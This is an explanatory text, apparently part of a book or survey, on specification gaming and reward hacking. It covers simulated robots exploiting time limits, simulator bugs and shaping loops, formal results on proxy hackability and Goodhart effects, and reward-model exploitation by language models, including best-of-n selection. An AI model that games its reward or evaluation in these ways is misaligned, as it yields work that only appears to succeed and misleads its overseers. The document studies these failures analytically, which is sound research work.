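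Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying up. Pardo and colleagues set a limit of 300 steps and included the remaining time in the agent's input. The agent learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the limit, which gained some extra distance but would have made it fall if the simulation had continued.

For tasks without a natural end, the remedy is to change how the algorithm estimates returns when an episode is cut off. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state as the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the state that follows, a step known as bootstrapping. The second term is zero at a real ending because nothing follows, but the algorithm should keep it at a cut-off, where more would have followed. With this change, an agent trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps,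 or about two hours.

Leaving the clock out of the agent's input causes a different problem, because the agent can't distinguish two situations that differ only in the time left and learns an average of their values. Without a clock or discounting, the Hopper agent sometimes learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying up. This was a failure of learning, because standing still earns less than hopping. The final leap earned more than continuing to hop, so it was a fault in the specification, at least if the aim was to keep moving.

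A small grid separates the effects. One corner pays 50 and the opposite corner 20, each move costs 1, staying put is free, and episodes last three steps. The rewards were the same for all three agents:

| Treatment of the time limit | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| A real ending, with no clock in the input | To head for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it |
| A real ending, with a clock in the input | To head for the nearest goal if there is time, and otherwise stay put |
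| A mere interruption, with bootstrapping | To head for the goal that pays 50 |

Episode cut-offs can also hide a behaviour's harmful consequences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions a drone that earns a reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. If training episodes end before the battery runs out, the return doesn't reflect the danger.

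### Actions, sensors and starting positions

A reward that would otherwise be adequate can fail because of the actions available to the agent. The catalogue describes a small robot that had to follow a marked path and was rewarded for staying on it. The robot could only turn left, turn right or move forward, but it could creep backwards by alternating left and right turns. It learned to move back and forth along a straight section to avoid the curve, where it might have lost the path. In another entry, a robotic arm had to slide a block to a target position on a table, but it moved the table instead. The designers had evidently assumed the table was fixed, but the simulator let it move.

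An agent's policy depends on what its sensors detect, and often its reward does too. One hobbyist connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded it for speed and for not triggering its bumpers. It learned to drive backwards because the Roomba has no bumpers at the back, so collisions in reverse did not reduce its reward. The only source is the hobbyist's tweet, but the mechanism is clear enough.

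An agent can score well by exploiting an accidental pattern in its environment instead of learning the intended skill. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidate designs and produce the next generation from altered copies of the best. In one experiment, simulated animals controlled by neural networks had to learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could tell what the next object was from the reward for the last one. The best networks did this and ignored nearly all their sensory input. Randomising the order solved the problem without changing how the networks were scored.

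A starting position can also let an agent score without learning the intended behaviour. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion, but they became tall and rigid and fell over, which converted the energy of their initial height into speed. Sims corrected this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

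Another researcher, Krcah, changed the score when a similar problem arose. Krcah was breeding creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity, but some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. The new score measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Very tall creatures then appeared with jumping scores almost ten times better. They kicked the foot of a long pole off the ground and toppled head first, so that the foot swung high into the air. The new score no longer rewarded standing tall, but it still rewarded falling from a height.

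### Simulators that permit the impossible

Researchers train robots in simulators because simulators are fast and a fall breaks nothing. But a simulator only approximates physics, and that approximation determines what each action does. Where it is wrong, a policy may earn reward through behaviour that would not work in reality.

Sims's swimming creatures exploited the way the simulator calculated motion. The simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and assumes that velocities stay constant within each step. The resulting error is small for ordinary movement but accumulates for fast movement. Creatures that quickly twitched small body parts gained energy from this error and swam unrealistically fast.

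In later work on soft robots by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The algorithm produced robots with only a few cells, and during the long steps their lowest cells sank into the floor before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed these cells out with an upward force, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and adjusted the time step.

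Errors in a simulator's arithmetic can also reward the wrong behaviour. In 1997 Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that brings aircraft to a halt when they land on a carrier, using a score that favoured low mechanical stress. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious. These solutions applied forces so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded a perfectly gentle landing, though the force would have been destructive to a real aircraft. Rewarding low stress was reasonable, and the fault lay entirely in how the simulator calculated the force.

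These cases come from evolutionary algorithms, so they show what a search guided by a score can find, but not how reinforcement learning would find it. The catalogue also has examples from reinforcement learning. In a game of hide-and-seek between simulated agents, seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, and hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area.

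Fixing bugs in an environment does not always stop an algorithm from exploiting it. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and supplied a well-tested energy model. The algorithm put every atom at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next solutions violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming* that the deeper problem is false assumptions about the world, which need not involve a simulator. For example, a system that directs real traffic might be misspecified because its designers assumed that the routing infrastructure had no software faults.

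Training directly on hardware rules out simulator exploits because no simulator is involved. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a legged robot for research, reports that one behaviour in early experiments earned a high reward in simulation, but the physical robot could not reproduce it. The problem did not arise when the robot learned directly on hardware, although the robot gradually wore holes in its feet.

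#### Simulators learned from data

A neural network trained on recordings to predict a robot's next state can serve as the simulator. Its mistakes are harder to find than a programming error because no line of code contains them. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined simulators of this kind for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. They were accurate on recordings held back from training but useless for training a policy, because none of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. Policies trained in simulators built from a single network fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes inside those simulators, but in all 80 episodes under physics.

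Further measurements point to the lack of falls in the training data as the cause. Given the true history of a robot that would fall within 0.2 seconds, the simulators predicted the fall in only 0 to 12 percent of cases. The failed policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original developers' policy. A network trained only on good walking has no basis for predicting what bad walking leads to, so a policy can walk badly in simulation without being penalised.

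Accuracy on recorded data is a poor test of a simulator because it averages errors over the recorded states, while training steers the policy towards states where the error raises the return. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) therefore proposes judging a simulator by the policy whose predicted return differs most from its real return. It also says that reinforcement learning will inevitably exploit the tiniest inaccuracies. That seems too strong, since an error that makes bad behaviour look even worse gives a policy nothing to exploit. But a designer can't tell from the average error which kind of error a simulator contains.

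### Reward shaping and the bicycle

Shaping rewards can create new loops. In the classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*).

Balancing alone needed no shaping. Randløv (1998) describes that stage in a Danish article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). The agent received the bicycle's lean angle, the speed and acceleration of the lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres, and on average the agent fell about 500 times before it mastered the task.

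Falling provides frequent feedback, but a beginner on a bicycle will hardly ever reach a distant goal by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, quotes their account of what followed. They had not penalised riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each circle it earned reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while moving away. A circle with a 20-metre radius contains about 40 metres of approach to a distant goal, so enough laps earn more than actually getting there. (The catalogue's summary has the bicycle circling the goal instead, a reminder to check its entries against the originals.)

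Klassen reduces the problem to a few positions in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. An agent that steps forward and back again earns (3 − 1) − 1 = 1 per round trip. Without discounting or a time limit, it can earn any amount by repeating this, so it never needs to reach the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because the round trip then gives −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus. The reward for a footballing robot in the catalogue had the same fault. The robot was rewarded for touching the ball, so it went to the ball and vibrated against it.

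#### A bonus that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this fix into a theorem. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. They proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever Φ the designer chooses.

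The proof needs only addition. Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. To keep the formulas short, count the first step's reward in full and discount from the second step on. This rescales every return equally and does not affect the ranking. The bonuses for the first three steps add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). They cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps, the same cancellation leaves

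γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task continues for ever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, and the first term vanishes again. Either way, the bonuses along any route total −Φ(s₀). Taking the average over chance events gives

J_shaped(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

where E[Φ(s₀)] is the average potential of the starting state. The policy has no influence on where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount and the order of all policies stays as it was. This covers more than the best policy: as Klassen notes, a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original one.

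A small error in the shaping formula can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a designer leaves it out of the bonus, using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A step that raises the potential by 3 now gains 3, and the step back loses only 3 × 0.99 = 2.97 because it is discounted by one more step. The round trip gains 0.03 from shaping alone. Similarly, if training treats a time limit at step T as the end of the episode but doesn't set the final potential to zero, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return, and a policy gains by being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

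Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form may change the best policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. Such a bonus isn't always harmful. For example, a reward for keeping to the centre of the lane may do no damage on the roads where a car trains, but its designer has no guarantee that it will preserve the best policy in every environment.

#### What the theorem leaves open

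Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, even when that ranking is wrong. In the earlier example, reaching the goal took 15 steps and totalled −5, while crashing at step 2 totalled −4. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, with zero at both endings and no discounting, every route gains 15, so reaching the goal now totals 10 and crashing totals 11. Crashing is still the best policy, by the same margin of 1. Most of the shaping bonus for crashing arrives on the last step, when the potential jumps from −14 to 0. A designer who removes this jump may well improve the behaviour, but doing so changes the task, and the theorem no longer applies.

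The theorem also concerns only the ranking of policies, not whether an algorithm will find the best one. For a learner that keeps a table of estimated values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the table with Φ. A good choice of Φ speeds up learning, and if Φ equals the true value of each state under the best policy, the agent only has to look one step ahead. A poor choice misdirects the agent until experience corrects the table, and training may stop before then.

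A recent experiment shows both limits. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built an environment with a known gap between proxy and true reward. A robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can vacuum up dirt one unit at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy is the number of squares that do not look dirty to a cheap sensor, and the true reward is the number of units delivered to the bin. Each unit that leaves the sensor's view ends up delivered, covered, or still in the robot when time runs out. The proxy's gain therefore exceeds the true reward by exactly the number of units covered or still in the robot.

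Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt ended with a proxy score of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while the one that delivered dirt ended with 23.9 and 3.6. The final proxy scores are almost equal, but covering is faster, just as hiding was quicker than tidying in the kitchen. Speed matters because later rewards are discounted during training, with γ at 0.95. The robot earns 1 when a dirty square disappears from view and nothing for the delivery itself. If covering removes a square every three steps, and a trip to the bin adds five steps between pickups, the four rewards have a discounted total of 2.76 for covering and 2.05 for delivering. The robot has a reason to visit the bin only because it cannot pick up a second unit while it carries the first, so it has no reason to deliver the last one.

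Osei then trained a neural network on the proxy for 500 episodes, with potential-based shaping that guided the robot to the nearest dirt and, once it was carrying some, to the bin. Under the final policy, the robot covered two squares and delivered nothing. The shaping could not give delivery any value beyond what the underlying reward already gave it.

The experiment is weaker evidence of a highly optimised exploit than the phrase "near-maximal proxy reward" suggests. The maximum score is 24, and a robot that does nothing scores 20 because the sensor already reads 20 squares as clean at the start. Osei gives the trained policy's final score as 23 but its gain as 2, which would make the score 22. Both figures are below the 23.9 that honest delivery averaged on the random layouts, so training had not found the best policy even as measured by the proxy. Part of the reason may be that the network's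 input contains the grid, the robot's position and whether the robot is carrying dirt, but no clock. Every episode stops after 40 steps, so the robot could not tell whether it still had time to reach the bin.

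## When does raising a proxy reward lower the true reward?

A robot that starts out doing little can often increase both the proxy reward and the true reward, because almost any activity in a messy kitchen is better than standing still. The rewards conflict later, when the robot has no idle time left and can raise the proxy only by giving up something that contributes to the true reward. We can work out mathematically when such a conflict exists and when training will run into it.

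### Policies as points in a region

Expected return looks like a complicated function of the policy, since an early action affects which states the agent reaches later. It becomes much simpler if we describe a policy by how often it does each thing. The occupancy measure η gives, for each state s and action a, the discounted frequency with which the agent takes that action in that state:

η(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

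To get the expected return, multiply each frequency by the reward for that state and action, and add up the results:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × η(s, a)

The policy and the environment determine the list of frequencies η, and the reward function supplies only the weights. True return and proxy return are therefore both linear functions of η. If a change in η raises the true return by 1, repeating that change raises it by 1 again.

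Some lists of frequencies are impossible. For example, a robot cannot put mugs in a cupboard without spending time getting there. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the fact that the possible lists form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region like a triangle or a cube, but usually with many more dimensions. Every point in the polytope is the list for some policy, and the corners are the lists for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S × (A − 1) dimensions. Because return is linear in the frequencies, at least one corner always has the highest return.

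The smallest useful example is a kitchen robot with a single state and three actions: tidy an item away, hide it, or wait. A policy is then three probabilities that add up to 1, and the region is a triangle. (The occupancy measure multiplies each probability by 1/(1 − γ), which changes no ranking, so the returns below are per step.) Two proxies for this robot differ only in what they pay for hiding:

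| Reward function | Tidy | Hide | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5-point proxy | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3-point proxy | 4 | 3 | 0 |

### Rewards that disagree about some pair of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the reward functions are unhackable, no change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, although a change may raise one return and leave the other unchanged. Whether two reward functions are hackable depends on which policies one considers.

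Their example is a robot that can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because it never ranks fewer clean rooms above more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards each room equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

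Even the safe cases become hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of cleaning the attic and otherwise does nothing. The proxy that ignores the kitchen gives this policy a return of 0.1 and gives 0 to a policy that always cleans the kitchen, although their true returns are 0.1 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every pair of policies identically or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

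Each non-trivial reward has a direction within the region along which its return rises fastest. Let a and b be steps of length 1 in the true reward's and the proxy's directions, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. The step a − b changes the true return in proportion to 1 − c and the proxy return in proportion to c − 1, so unless c is 1, the true return rises and the proxy return falls. A small enough step in the direction of a − b from a point inside the region stays inside, and every point there belongs to a policy, so the two rewards rank the policies at the start and end of the step in opposite orders. If c is 1, the two rewards have the same direction and rank all policies the same way.

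In the one-state kitchen, suppose a robot tidies, hides and waits a third of the time each. If the probability of hiding falls by 0.2 and the probabilities of tidying and waiting each rise by 0.1, the true return rises by 0.4, but the return on the 3-point proxy falls by 0.2 (0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2).

The proof works in any part of the region that has volume, so considering only good policies does not avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to all policies within a small margin of the best return, and to all policies that are nearly deterministic. Near the tidying corner, for example, a robot that tidies 95 percent of the time and hides 5 percent gets 3.95 on the 3-point proxy and a true return of 3.80. One that tidies 96 percent of the time and waits 4 percent gets 3.84 on both. The two rewards still rank these policies in opposite orders, but the true returns differ by only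 0.04.

The result is different when the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies. If it must always tidy, always hide or always wait, the 3-point proxy ranks them in that order, while the true reward ranks tidying first and the other two equal. No preference is reversed, so the pair is unhackable. The 5-point proxy is still hackable, because it ranks hiding first. Skalse and colleagues prove that on a finite list every reward function has a non-trivial unhackable partner with a different ranking. Such a partner can be found by changing the reward function gradually and stopping as soon as two policies tie, just before their order would reverse.

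*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem, which fails if all the occupancy measures lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a second reward can only rank them the same way as the first, reverse the ranking or tie them. The correction matters little in practice. A more serious limit is that a neural network can usually adjust its action probabilities continuously, so training is not restricted to a finite set of policies.

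The same paper extends the impossibility result from rewards to simulators. The proof needs a different method because return is not linear in the probabilities of moving from one state to another, but the conclusion is similar. On any set of policies with volume, a learned simulator and the real environment rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all the policies identically or one of the two gives every policy the same return.

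It also gives a graded version, which counts a disagreement only if both returns differ by more than a tolerance ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most 0.001. With γ at 0.9, the theorem rules out disagreements larger than about 0.1, when the highest possible return is 10. With γ at 0.99, it rules out only those larger than about 10, when the highest possible return is 100. For the same simulator error, the theorem therefore allows disagreements ten times as large, relative to the highest possible return, when the agent plans ten times as far ahead.

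### Why the true return can rise and then fall

If a proxy is hackable, some step raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, but training may never take that step. Karwowski and colleagues therefore follow a policy's path through the region as optimisation raises the proxy. They measure how similar two rewards are by the angle between their directions. At 0 degrees, the rewards rank all policies identically. At 90 degrees, a step in the proxy's direction leaves the true return unchanged. They measure the angle within the region, so differences that no policy can affect do not count. For example, a potential-based shaping bonus changes the reward function but not this angle.

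In the one-state kitchen, the angle to the true reward is about 71 degrees for the 5-point proxy and 46 degrees for the 3-point proxy. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the 5-point proxy fastest:

| Stage | Tidy | Hide | Wait | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| No waiting left | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | 4.56 | 1.78 |
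| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |

At first the robot replaces waiting with useful work and hiding, in a ratio of one to two, and both returns rise. Once the probability of waiting reaches zero, at an edge of the triangle, the robot can raise the proxy only by hiding items that it would otherwise have tidied away. Replacing all its remaining tidying with hiding raises the proxy return by 0.44 and lowers the true return by 1.78.

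The first stretch always raises the true return if the path starts inside the region and the angle is below 90 degrees. When the path meets a boundary, it turns to follow the part of the proxy's direction that runs along the boundary. This new direction may or may not lower the true return. With the 3-point proxy, the robot reaches the same edge with a true return of 2.29, then turns towards tidying and ends at 4, the best possible true return.

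For the true return to fall along a boundary, the angle between the two rewards must be larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and a line pointing straight out through the boundary. Both kitchen proxies meet this condition but only one leads to a fall, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient. It explains why a proxy closer to the true reward is safer. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that each turn makes the proxy rise more slowly for the distance travelled. The path then runs at a wider angle to the proxy's direction and can more easily lower the true return, so a fall becomes more likely as optimisation continues. This fits the curves other researchers have measured with reward models.

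This explanation assumes steepest ascent, in which each step through the region raises the proxy as much as any step of that length could. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly such a path. That is plausible but unproven, because an algorithm that trains a neural network takes its steps in the space of the network's parameters instead.

#### A rule for stopping early

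If we know that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy, we can work out when to stop. Let φ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the direction in which the policy is moving. The angle between the true reward and the direction of movement is then at most φ + θ. The true return can fall only if that angle exceeds 90 degrees, so it is safe to continue as long as φ is at most 90° − θ. The cosine of φ is the rate at which the proxy is rising, per unit of distance, divided by the fastest rate possible. Training should therefore stop as soon as

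rate of proxy gain < sin(θ) × fastest possible rate

With the 5-point proxy, the rate is 3.74 in the first stretch and 0.71 along the edge. The threshold is sin(71°) × 3.74, or about 3.54, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true return is highest on the path. With the 3-point proxy, the rate falls from 2.94 to 0.71 and the threshold is 2.12. The rule again stops training at the edge, but the robot ends up with a true return of 2.29 when it could have had 4.

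The loss arises because the rule guards against a fall in every possible true reward within the angle θ, including some that would have fallen along the edge, without identifying which one is correct. Someone also has to estimate θ. If the estimate is too high, training stops sooner than necessary, and if it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

#### How often the fall occurs

Karwowski and colleagues looked for the effect in small environments: grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy under increasing pressure and recorded the true return.

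The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. Stopping early prevented all of these falls, but it also sacrificed true return in many cases where continuing would have been harmless. The average loss of true return was about 10 percent in the random environments, 20 percent in the trees, 30 percent in the plain grids and 44 percent in the grids with a cliff. The median loss in the random environments was only 0.1 percent.

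In follow-up tests on random environments, the true reward tended to fall further when the angle was wider (correlation 0.29). It also tended to fall further when the discount factor was higher, but that correlation was only 0.07. The number of states made no detectable difference.

The 19.3 percent figure does not estimate how often real reward functions fail, because designers do not make errors by mixing random numbers into a correct reward. The experiment is better evidence about why the true reward falls. The researchers used value iteration, which computes good policies from full knowledge of the environment, so the falls cannot be due to a neural network generalising poorly or to a lack of experience.

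### Aims the reward leaves out

The kitchen robot eventually had no spare time left. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the same problem for resources in general. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but a constraint limits how much of everything is possible. The proxy covers some of these attributes and omits at least one.

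Suppose two attributes, x₁ and x₂, share a budget of 10. The true utility is ln x₁ + ln x₂, and the proxy is x₁ alone.

| x₁ (the proxy) | x₂ (omitted) | Budget used | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.39 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 3.18 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 | −0.01 |

The system first spends the unused half of the budget on x₁, which does no harm. Once the budget is used up, the system can raise x₁ only by taking from x₂. At (9, 1), moving another 0.1 from x₂ to x₁ adds 0.01 to the utility through x₁ and subtracts 0.11 through x₂. The best split is (5, 5), with a utility of 3.22, so optimising the proxy brought the utility close to its maximum before doing any damage. If the system continues, x₂ approaches zero and the utility falls without limit.

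Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimising such a proxy settles at a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. This need not lower the true utility. If the true utility in the example were x₁ + x₂, it would stay at 10 however much of one attribute the system traded for the other.

Their main theorem identifies when the damage is unlimited. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach that level is bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, complete optimisation of any incomplete proxy pushes the true utility below any given level. This result does not depend on the optimisation algorithm. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can be optimised without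 this guarantee of harm.

The condition holds, for example, if each further unit of an attribute adds less utility relative to its cost, and if utilities and costs add up across attributes, with costs that never become negligible. Many human aims have diminishing returns of this kind. The assumption that an attribute can fall far enough is more demanding. In one of their examples, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Whichever two attributes the proxy contained, the system eventually left people worse off than at the start. But if no attribute can go below zero, the loss is limited. Maximising the sum of the two attributes in the proxy then leaves utility at no less than 14.1, compared with 20 for an even split.

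Optimising an incomplete proxy can also raise the true utility at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it does if the system wastes nothing and the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the example with a budget of 10, x₁ is the right target at (1, 4), where it is scarce, but not at (6, 4).

### How a small error can produce a bad policy

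Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its error on unseen examples, but they care about regret, the gap between the best achievable true return and the true return of the policy that training produces. Fluri and colleagues divide this gap by the difference between the best and worst achievable returns, so regret ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). They found that a reward model can have a low error on its own data and still yield a poor policy. This result is easy to reproduce on a small scale.

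Suppose a language model has a thousand possible answers to a prompt and starts out giving each equally often. The true quality of the answers runs from 0 to 1. The reward model scores 999 of them perfectly but gives the last one, which is worthless, a 2. The average error on the language model's initial answers is 2/1000, or 0.002, which would look excellent in a test. A test set of 500 random answers has a 61 percent chance of not containing the misscored answer. Yet the policy that maximises the reward model's score always gives that answer, so its regret is 1.

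The test covers a point in the region of occupancy measures where the policy rarely uses the exploit, but optimisation moves the policy to a corner of that region where all it does is use the exploit.

Better accuracy does help, as Fluri and colleagues also found. In the example, a worthless answer can outscore the best one only if the reward model's errors on those two answers add up to at least 1. Each answer makes up a thousandth of the data, so the average error would have to be at least 0.001, and any smaller average rules out a regret of 1. But if the starting policy gives a particular answer only once in a billion times, the average error has to be below a billionth to give the same protection. Language models have far more than a billion possible answers, so this kind of guarantee, though correct in principle, is almost impossible to check by sampling.

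Even a large error in the reward model leaves the best policy unchanged if the model still ranks all outputs correctly. But a correct ranking does not guarantee a good result within a given amount of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the true reward can rise arbitrarily slowly even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if the scores barely vary across the outputs that the policy currently produces. Policy gradient methods then make little progress because the gradient is very small. A less accurate reward model that gives those outputs more widely spread scores can produce faster progress.

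#### Choosing the best of several answers

Rare reward errors can also dominate when optimisation involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

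Suppose all answers are ranked by proxy reward, and true quality rises steadily from 0 to 0.95 across the bottom 95 percent, while the top 5 percent are exploits with a quality of 0. One random answer has an expected quality of 0.45. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 answers raises this to 0.62, but the highest-scoring of 10 gives 0.52 and of 50 only 0.07, because a large sample nearly always contains an exploit.

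Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible patterns as n increases. The true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Their theorem is too general in stating that the true reward has at most one turning point whenever it is bounded and never negative. Suppose answers have a quality of 1 if their score is below the 90th percentile, 0 from there to the 99th, 1 from there to the 99.9th, and 0 above that. The expected quality is 0.91 for a single answer, 0.27 for the highest-scoring of 30, 0.69 for the highest-scoring of 300 and 0.05 for the highest-scoring of 3,000, which makes two turning points. The claim does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. With a more irregular reward model, a developer who sees quality recover after a dip cannot assume that it won't fall again as n increases.

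### Whether hackability predicts harm

Almost all pairs of reward functions are hackable, so one can object that the label does not separate dangerous proxies from harmless ones. The 3-point proxy is hackable, yet a robot that fully optimises it tidies all the time. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A pair can count as hackable because of behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to discover and which would do no harm if it did. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change.

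Experiments by Karwowski and colleagues support the objection. The theorem implies that every non-trivial proxy at an angle above zero is hackable, but the true return rose and then fell in fewer than one case in five. The other cases were not all successes, since a policy can fall short of the best true return even if its true return never declines during training.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, adds that a shortfall from the best return is itself a poor measure of harm, because a policy can be far from optimal and still leave people better off. The paper proposes two other points of comparison. The baseline value is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected true return when the course of events has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it comes from the simplest probability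 distribution over histories, such as one that picks every state at random. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η (here a number between 0 and 1, not an occupancy measure) if

V ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal)

In the kitchen example, suppose the family earns a true return of 1 per step by tidying up without a robot, and a kitchen with its contents scattered at random is worth −19. The robot trained on the 3-point proxy ends at 4 and is a benefit. The one trained on the 5-point proxy is a benefit at its peak of 1.78 but a detriment at its end point of 0, where the kitchen is somewhat messier than it was without a robot. By then this robot has hacked its reward as thoroughly as it can, but the loss of 1 is a twentieth of the distance from 1 to −19, so its performance is catastrophic only to degree 0.05.

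The paper calculates the two values for a 48 by 48 grid with one desirable and one undesirable location. Past human activity has brought the world near the desirable location, and continued activity tends to bring it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from the expected improvement. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that reduced the return to 7 would do harm to degree 0.1, while one that reduced it to 0 would have undone everything people had achieved and prevented everything they were going to achieve.

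Research on correlated proxies makes a similar comparison with a single reference policy, but one reference point can only show that a policy is worse, not how much worse on a meaningful scale. The two-point measure requires estimates of both values, and nobody can compute the second exactly outside a toy world. The measure also does not predict harm. The grid example contains no trained agent, so it gives no evidence about how often a misspecified reward leads to a catastrophe. A prediction would require knowing both the stakes, which this measure describes, and which policies the agent passes through during training.

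## How does policy optimisation find an exploit and settle on it?

An exploit does no damage until the policy uses it. Developers train language models mainly with policy gradient methods, which change the policy in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the expected proxy reward. How quickly these methods make an exploit more common depends on its proxy reward and on how often the policy already produces it.

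### Probability times advantage

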